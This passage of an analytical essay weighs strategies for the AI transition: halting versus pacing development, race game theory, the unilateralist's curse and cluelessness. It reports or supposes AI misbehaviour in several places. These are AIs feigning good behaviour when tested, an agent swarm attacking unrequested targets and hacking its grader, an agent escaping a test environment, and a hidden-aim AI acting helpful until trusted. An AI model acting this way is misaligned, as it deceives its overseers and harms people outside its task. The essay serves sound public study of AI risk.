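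An even newer proposal is to make deals with AI systems that are misaligned and very capable, but not yet able to take over on their own. If nobody discovers the misalignment, their successors may take over. An independent organisation could therefore offer the early systems a reward for admitting that they are misaligned and helping with alignment. To make the offer believable, the organisation would never lie to AI systems, would honour small deals first, and would hold the money in escrow.

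Deals of this kind are useful only if that period occurs. The value of the space institute, which would study topics such as data centres in orbit and claims to resources beyond Earth, also depends on a particular future. Forethought is much less confident about this project because space may become important only late in the transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse order the projects by how excited they are about them and do not claim that each one helps in most scenarios. A project doesn't have to if enough people take up different ones, so a donor choosing a single project has more reason to ask for robustness than a movement that can support all eight.

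### Scenarios that nobody listed

The main weakness of robustness is that it covers only the scenarios someone thought to list. Suppose the table should have included a fourth scenario, in which AI systems learn to behave well whenever testers might be watching. Independent testers would then declare dangerous systems safe, and companies would deploy them more widely. If testing scores −12 in this scenario, speeding up −10 and doing nothing 0, the largest regrets become 12 for testing, 14 for speeding up and 8 for doing nothing. Doing nothing is now the robust choice, even though the payoffs in the original three scenarios haven't changed.

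Analysts who use Lempert's methods try to reduce this problem by searching for failures. In one study of climate policy, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert compared taxes and subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The last step in such an analysis is to search the remaining possibilities for cases where the recommended policy does badly, and to use any such cases to design a better one. Analysts could use the fourth scenario in the same way to design a better testing programme, with tests built to catch deception. But the search covers only what the model can represent, and the lists of 2021 and 2026 are based on judgement, without a model of this kind.

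By 2025, Karnofsky himself thought people would always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. He told 80,000 Hours that even alignment research could do tremendous harm, for instance by giving people a false sense of security. As he learned about more considerations, his estimate of the chance that any one project helps moved closer to 50%. He was more hopeful about the whole effort, because if many people each have a slightly better than even chance of doing good, and their mistakes are mostly unrelated, their combined effect is much more likely to be positive. This argument is weaker if the list of scenarios leaves one out, because people who plan from the same list will tend to make the same mistake.

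## Why do people who share the belief recommend opposite policies?

Karnofsky's list of actions leaves out the questions that believers in a pivotal century argue about most: whether anyone should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), how fast, and who should build it first. Some believers spend their careers working toward opposite outcomes on these questions.

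### Caution and competition

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky traced the split to two ways of seeing the AI transition. People who use the "caution" frame focus on how carefully the transition happens, while those who use the "competition" frame focus on who leads it.

Behind the caution frame is a ranking of outcomes, from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI. AI systems push humanity aside.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. People keep control of their AI systems, but rival countries or coalitions race to multiply and expand. This could end in war, or in one person ruling much of the galaxy for good.
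3. Negotiation and governance. Countries agree limits in advance, for instance on how many digital people each may create.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what they want from the future.

Adversarial maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. Whichever is worse, haste makes both more likely, and reflection takes time. People who use this frame therefore want to build trust between the major powers, for example through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of military conflict. They would discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and encourage labs to think hard before publishing research or scaling it up.

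In the competition frame, the government of the country that first automates research could decide how to handle the resulting explosion of new technologies, and the leading company's leaders would also have unusual influence. So it matters a great deal whether that government is authoritarian and whether it understands the risks. People who feel sure they can judge this push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up the labs they trust. They would see giving such a lab a billion dollars as helpful, while people who favor the caution frame would see it as dangerous.

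Karnofsky took both frames seriously, but he feared that people would favour the competition frame for bad reasons. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal failure such as sloppy design, and people are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a lab is also lucrative and exciting, while misaligned AI is abstract and reminds people of *The Terminator*. These are reasons to distrust the competition frame's appeal, but they don't show that the frame is wrong, since a dictatorship might be about to win.

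Either frame can also support the policy usually associated with the other. For example, someone who mainly fears carelessness might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a long enough lead to take its time later.

### Halting superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers which goals have resulted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to diverge from human ones as systems grow more powerful, much as people evolved a taste for energy-rich sugar and later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity and leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.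 They think it makes no difference who builds it, because a democracy's superintelligence would be as deadly as a dictatorship's. They want an international ban, which governments would uphold by force if necessary.

The signers of a public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can support this without thinking that extinction is nearly certain, as long as they think developers should have to show that they can avoid it.

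Under one detailed plan for such a ban, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them, and the law would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI applications.

### Taking part, and taking the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. Since several companies can build powerful AI, a careful one can lower the overall risk if the others copy it, which Amodei calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice,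 he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Karnofsky gave a similar account in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said a company that keeps up with its rivals can make safety measures cheap enough for those rivals to adopt, push them to develop their own, and tell the world how its models behave in use. He compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, which funded campaigns asking food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many companies quickly agreed, and he guessed that they had kept at least half of the pledges. The campaigns aimed to make conditions better rather than good, and he accepts the same limit for AI. He thinks governments would have to end the race by holding everyone to the same rules to get the risk really low.

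Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company in the lead has more influence on its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the field. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to a standard of safety that is still far too low. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Amodei can't answer this objection with his story about recruits, because the story concerns how much safety rivals add, not how much faster they build.

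Others care most about which country is ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and could soon lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes very fast. Because the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage, he wanted the United States to guard its labs against Chinese espionage and eventually run a government AGI project. He also argued that with a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken.

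Anthropic has made a milder version of this argument. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, it said "the need for democracies to keep the lead" deserved more urgency. That year the Chinese company DeepSeek joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. Amodei responded that export controls on chips had become even more important, according to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised people who call for extreme action on AI without enough evidence. As the news site Semafor summarised it, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

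### Limiting the pace

Amodei became more cautious between January and September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

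Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment in the weak models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, so he now supports taking part, keeping a lead and limiting the pace at the same time.

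Pacing can mean very different speeds. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comparison of pausing to stepping on the brakes, and of pacing to not bolting a giant rocket engine to the car. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is much closer to a halt than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

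OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should give people more power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, takes the proposal to mean that there are no limits.

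Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations.

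In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Loss is measured before that stage, so a company could stay within the agreed limit and still make its models more capable.

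### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer wants everyone to slow down but does better by racing no matter what the others do. The payoffs in this table are invented, and company A's comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by slowing. If they could sign an agreement to slow, with a penalty of more than 1 unit for breaking it, each company would do better by slowing whatever the other did, and both would have a reason to sign.

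Karnofsky told Wiblin that this picture explains almost nothing about AI risk. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of having the most successful business of all time. The next table therefore pairs a cautious company, whose payoff is listed first, with a committed racer that would rather race even if everyone else stopped.

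| | Committed racer slows | Committed racer races |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious company slows** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **Cautious company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |

The committed racer gets 3 when both race and only 1 when both slow, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. A penalty would have to exceed 3 units to make it slow down. If the cautious company pulls out of the race, the racer's payoff rises from 3 to 4. Karnofsky expects rivals to be delighted if Anthropic withdraws, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier.

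This changes what a cautious person should do. In a prisoner's dilemma, as with littering, it makes sense to ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like you acted as you do. Karnofsky considered the case in which everyone who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off, because the committed racers would take the investment and much of the talent. An appeal for mutual restraint won't move them, but they might respond to evidence that changes their minds, safety measures so easy to adopt that they wouldn't refuse, or a law with large enough penalties.

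But taking part is the better choice in the table only because the cautious company gets 2 by racing against a committed racer and 1 by standing aside. Those figures assume that the safety its presence adds outweighs the danger from speeding up the race. If Mowshowitz's objection is right, the 2 might be a 0, and the company should withdraw even though its rival will carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares would put a catastrophe for both companies in every cell where anyone builds superintelligence, so they would say the racer is wrong about its own interests.

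Since Karnofsky spoke in July 2025, leading developers have sounded much less committed to racing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

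If they mean it, the game may be easier to solve than it looks in either table. Each company might prefer a joint slowdown even to racing alone, and race only because it fears the others will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players need only a reliable way to see that the others have slowed, not penalties.

However, a company that wants to race loses little by endorsing a slowdown that it expects never to happen. Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its intentions. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Even so, one capable developer that refuses to slow down could be enough to make Karnofsky right, and the leaders mentioned here who have endorsed pacing all work for American companies.

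### The disagreements underneath

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard people think alignment is. If solving it would take decades, any race probably ends in the worst outcome in Karnofsky's ranking, and having a lead doesn't help. If it is easy, the winner's AI will do what the winner wants, so who wins matters most.

Evidence about alignment affects some people's views more than others'. One alarming incident helped to change Amodei's mind, but a long run of good behaviour by AI models should do much less to reassure supporters of a halt. Karnofsky explained to Wiblin that an AI with hidden aims might do best by being helpful and harmless until people had put it in charge of everything. Supporters of a halt would have more reason to be reassured if researchers could identify a model's goals from its inner workings and could keep finding faults that colleagues planted in ever stronger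 models. If researchers kept failing such tests, the companies would have reason to move towards a halt. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

People also disagree about whether a leader would use its lead to be careful. Suppose the effort to get ahead brings superintelligence forward by *a* months and gives the leader an advantage of *m* months, of which it spends a share *s* on safety. The net time gained for safety is *sm* − *a*. If *a* is 3 and *m* is 12, the leader must spend a quarter of its lead on safety just to make up for the three months lost. Amodei's point about bacteria supports the strategy of getting ahead, since a month of research on advanced models may be worth several on weak ones. The best evidence for the strategy would be a leader that held back an important model while its rivals caught up, while a leader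 that used each advantage to get further ahead would strengthen the case against it.

A treaty also depends on verification. Inspectors can count chips, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, so a fixed cap on computation permits more capable models every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, who for this reason prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to computation, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Trial inspections, in which a government hides training runs for inspectors to find, could help to show whether a halt could be verified. If the inspectors reliably found the runs, Amodei would have less reason to call a halt infeasible, but if they kept missing them, supporters of a halt would have to explain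 how to enforce it against a country that cheats.

Many of the remaining differences are about whom to trust. In 2021 Karnofsky could not name a government he felt great about. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why an industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends the distrust to effective altruism, the movement many believers belong to. Amodei responds by asking for legislation and letting outside evaluators in. Those evaluators could supply some of the evidence sceptics want if they published findings a company would have preferred to hide and the company changed its plans as a result.

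## How can an action meant to help make things worse?

Attempts to make AI safer usually involve the same companies, researchers and investors that are making it more powerful, so they can easily add to its power too. A model that reliably does what people ask is less dangerous, but it is also a better product, and the revenue from it pays for larger models. Even successful safety research can therefore bring transformative AI closer. It can also create the false sense of security that Karnofsky warned of, by correcting only the faults people notice.

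Warnings can also backfire. They can tempt some people to build AI first, as Karnofsky feared, and they can look like advertising. Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Even if the sceptics are wrong, their suspicion will lead people to discount sincere warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

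Rules can do harm if people write them before they know what to regulate. Kaplan objects to a limit based on perplexity, for example, because companies could obey it by moving their effort to a later stage of training. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own policy for managing severe risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old version as requiring the company to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, one reason was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

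Anthropic's main reason, however, was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and its rivals did not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments it abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who argued for the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though he admits that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. If some of them took jobs or gave support because they thought so, dropping the rule may have done more harm than its bad design did.

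Money can bias the people who are supposed to notice when well-meant work does harm. A research group whose donors own shares in an AI company has a reason not to conclude that the company should stop, even if no donor asks for anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, listed his salary and shares among the things that might distort his views. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the shares lost their value.

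### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought frontier AI organisations could give safety researchers somewhere to work, make their field more respectable, and influence policy if transformative AI was near. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only to reduce risk.

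One of those groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project.

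Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board by 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI. Critics of the grant say that a funder concerned about AI safety helped to start the race it feared.

In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky said it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. The defender thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and become a for-profit sooner, or received more from its other backers. Another commenter replied by comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors.

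On those figures, $30 million buys 30 draws. If OpenAI had no other money, the draws would give it a 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26%, chance of a breakthrough. If it already had $300 million to spend, they would raise its chance by only 1.3 percentage points, from 95.1% to 96.4%. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the 1.3-point estimate may be closer to the truth, but nobody knows how much of the pledge OpenAI could have collected in time.

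The defender also said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns on the board, but that it was hard to establish what difference this had made. That is a problem for the defence, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more the case for the grant depends on the board seat, and nobody can find out what OpenAI would have done with someone else in that seat.

### Learning from human feedback

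Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system on people's preferences. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, when he was at OpenAI, and his team later applied it to language models. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

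In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still defends the work. He thought researchers had to get the basic method working before they could move on to the harder problems he hoped to reach, such as how people can judge an AI's actions when they can't easily see the consequences. He also argues that holding such methods back would make people underestimate what AI can do, so progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

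A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The two came closer to agreeing when the critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, since an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of that, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic still expected the extra investment to speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

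The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he thought it wasn't viable as a product. He had read that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that RLHF made chatbots commercially viable. But the claim about its training was a guess, and the two chatbots may have differed in other ways.

Another commenter thought Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If he brought RLHF forward by a year, the world got better products a year earlier, but researchers could also start studying how the method fails a year earlier. We can't know when someone else would have invented it, and even if we did, we would know only how large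 the effect was, and still not whether it was good or bad.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) supports Christiano's position. The company says that RLHF was real safety research and that its own later methods would have been impossible without it. Anthropic is not neutral here, since Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI and persuaded him to use feedback from real people in the first project.

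### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and founded Anthropic. They were worried about safety, but the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that they had also quarrelled over power and credit. Anthropic argued that people who cared about safety had to build large, very capable models themselves, because some dangers might appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. The company acknowledged that this could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. After training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it delayed the public release until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

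This restraint became harder to maintain as the company needed more money. Its biggest early funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and Google then invested $300 million. In the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked what releasing Claude could achieve apart from intensifying an arms race. By September 2026, Fortune described Anthropic and OpenAI as in steep competition and preparing to go public.

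Supporters of taking part in the race think founding Anthropic did more good than harm. Carlsmith feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a frontier company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders often can't, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do so. But he is "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company is good for the world, and he worries that it employs too many of the people who work on AI safety.

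Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon told readers Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. That belief may be true, but any company could hold it about itself, and if several do, each has a reason to speed up.

Anthropic's supporters can point out that rival companies have adopted similar safety frameworks. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, objects that pressure from regulators could explain this equally well. Testing whether founding Anthropic helped would require knowing what would have happened otherwise, which no evidence can settle. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or just faster, and Google's $300 million might have gone to a less cautious company.

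### The unilateralist's curse

Only a few people had to agree to each of these decisions, even if many others with the same aims would have advised against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this alone makes harmful acts too likely. Suppose *n* people could each carry out a harmful act, and each independently has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

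| Chance that each person misjudges the act | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

If any one of ten people can take a harmful action, and each correctly decides against it nine times out of ten, someone will still take it 65% of the time. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but only one of them had to believe that a few rabbits could do little harm.

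The formula assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If everyone would make exactly the same mistake, the probability stays at 10%, however many people there are. People in effective altruism often read the same essays and know one another, so the curse may be weaker among them than the table suggests. But their agreement is also weaker evidence that an act is good.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is to share evidence and arguments before acting. This may not produce agreement, and it is impossible when releasing the information is itself the dangerous act.

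People can also allow for the curse privately. Someone about to act alone should consider that their decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the others saw something wrong. They should therefore require a larger expected benefit than they would if nobody else could act, and the more people who could act, the larger that benefit should be.

The remaining remedy is for people to defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree. They could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could act only if they think a majority would approve. In the example with ten people, the chance that at least six wrongly favour the act is about 1 in 7,000.

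When any member of a group can act alone, a vote prevents more mistakes than private caution. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* analyses a case in which 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publishing a risky paper would do good. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper is almost certain to appear. If they were perfectly rational, each would publish only about 15% of the time when the paper looked good to them. A harmful paper would then appear about 43% of the time, and a good one would stay unpublished about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, the group would make either mistake less than 2% of the time.

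Voting raises the question of who should vote. A poll of AI companies would leave out everyone who decided not to start one because they thought it too dangerous, as well as the public, who would bear most of the consequences. Another limitation is that the curse applies only to people who are trying to do good. If Karnofsky is right that many developers simply want to win, a vote among cautious people might stop only the cautious ones.

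### When one veto is enough

The same mathematics makes good acts less likely when everyone has to agree. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a good act harmful, and any of them can block it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could have returned from the dead if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A rule that nobody may act on AI until every expert approves would guard against harmful acts by individuals, but it would also let one mistaken expert block a good act.

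History also gives some reason to doubt that people should conform more. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of punishment. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, but suspect that people remember the successes better. They also argue that the curse could have been useful when societies were too deferential but still be dangerous in modern science, which rewards people for being first. The same seems true of AI, where companies and researchers gain a great deal by moving first.

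### Rules for actions of unclear sign

People who take these dangers seriously tend to recommend favoring reversible steps, consulting others before acting, publishing one's reasoning and watching for signs of harm. The OpenAI grant is a good test of this advice because Open Philanthropy tried to follow something like all four.

Open Philanthropy could stop the money fairly easily, since it planned to pay $10 million a year and decide after three years whether to renew the grant. Its endorsement was harder to take back, since any researchers who joined OpenAI because a safety funder had approved of it would not leave when the payments ended. If Hoffman was right that the endorsement was what OpenAI gained, Open Philanthropy could reverse only the less important part of its decision.

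Open Philanthropy also consulted AI labs, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. But two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Consulting people reduces the risk of error only to the extent that they can make different mistakes and are free to say no.

Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published its reasons, which is more than most donors do. But it let OpenAI's staff review the text first, and said it would be prohibitively difficult to explain fully why the grant was so large. Outsiders such as Hoffman could criticise the published decision, but only after Open Philanthropy had made it.

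The weakest part was the plan to watch for harm. Open Philanthropy intended to ask each year whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities, whether the two organisations still agreed about risk, and whether OpenAI was still a leader in the field. None of these questions addressed whether the grant was speeding up a race. If OpenAI pulled ahead and its rivals hurried to catch up, OpenAI's lead would have counted in favour of continuing. The plan would have been more useful if it had named a result that would make Karnofsky resign from the board, such as OpenAI releasing a model over the objections of its own safety staff.

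## Does uncertainty about consequences leave no reason to act?

People still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant and RLHF, both only about a decade old, did more good than harm. Believers in a pivotal century care about effects over thousands or even billions of years. If the long-run future matters as much as they think, an action's value depends almost entirely on its long-run effects, which people are worst at foreseeing. Every choice would then be hugely important, but people would have no reason to choose one option over another.

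The paralysis objection is that nobody can honestly put a probability on whether an action will succeed. This is a stronger claim than that predictions often fail, because a prediction that often fails can still justify acting. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a 60% chance of success is enough.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a different child as a result. That child will affect countless others. Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) that these effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself and won't cancel out exactly. For example, if an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average.

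Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her, and there is no more reason to believe one story than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, which depends only on the foreseeable benefit of helping her. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

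Someone faces complex cluelessness when they have weighty reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects from an action, and no clear way to balance them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Cluelessness* points out that faster economic growth might make people more patient and cooperative, but might also worsen climate change. These mechanisms differ and each has its own evidence, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. Most disputes about AI have this structure. A careful company, for example, might lead its rivals to raise their standards but also to hurry.

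Greaves is not sure how much this should trouble anyone. People face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a degree, decide whether to have children or vote on whether to go to war, and most manage to decide. She suggests that constant paralysis over such choices would be close to a mental illness. Either people who want to do good worry too much about complex cluelessness, or something else explains their discomfort.

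### When a probability is a range

An imprecise credence can represent this kind of uncertainty by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows any probability *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 that an action helps, and the action has a value of 1 if it helps and −1 if it does harm. Its expected value is 2*p* − 1, which is −0.2 when *p* is 0.4 and +0.4 when *p* is 0.7. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so acting is better than doing nothing at the top of the range and worse at the bottom.

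Under a common decision rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Here the rule permits the action but doesn't require it. The rule would require the action if new evidence moved the whole range above 0.5, and forbid it if new evidence moved the whole range below 0.5.

The two options are not equally good. If they were, adding a small bonus to one would settle the choice. But if acting also brought a guaranteed gain of 0.1, its expected value would range from −0.1 to +0.5, and the rule would still not favor either option.

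In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this rule to a choice that most effective altruists consider easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on the average treat for a seriously ill child. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bed nets, saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. But saving children's lives may increase the population, or decrease it if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad. Saving lives might also slightly alter the risk of human extinction.

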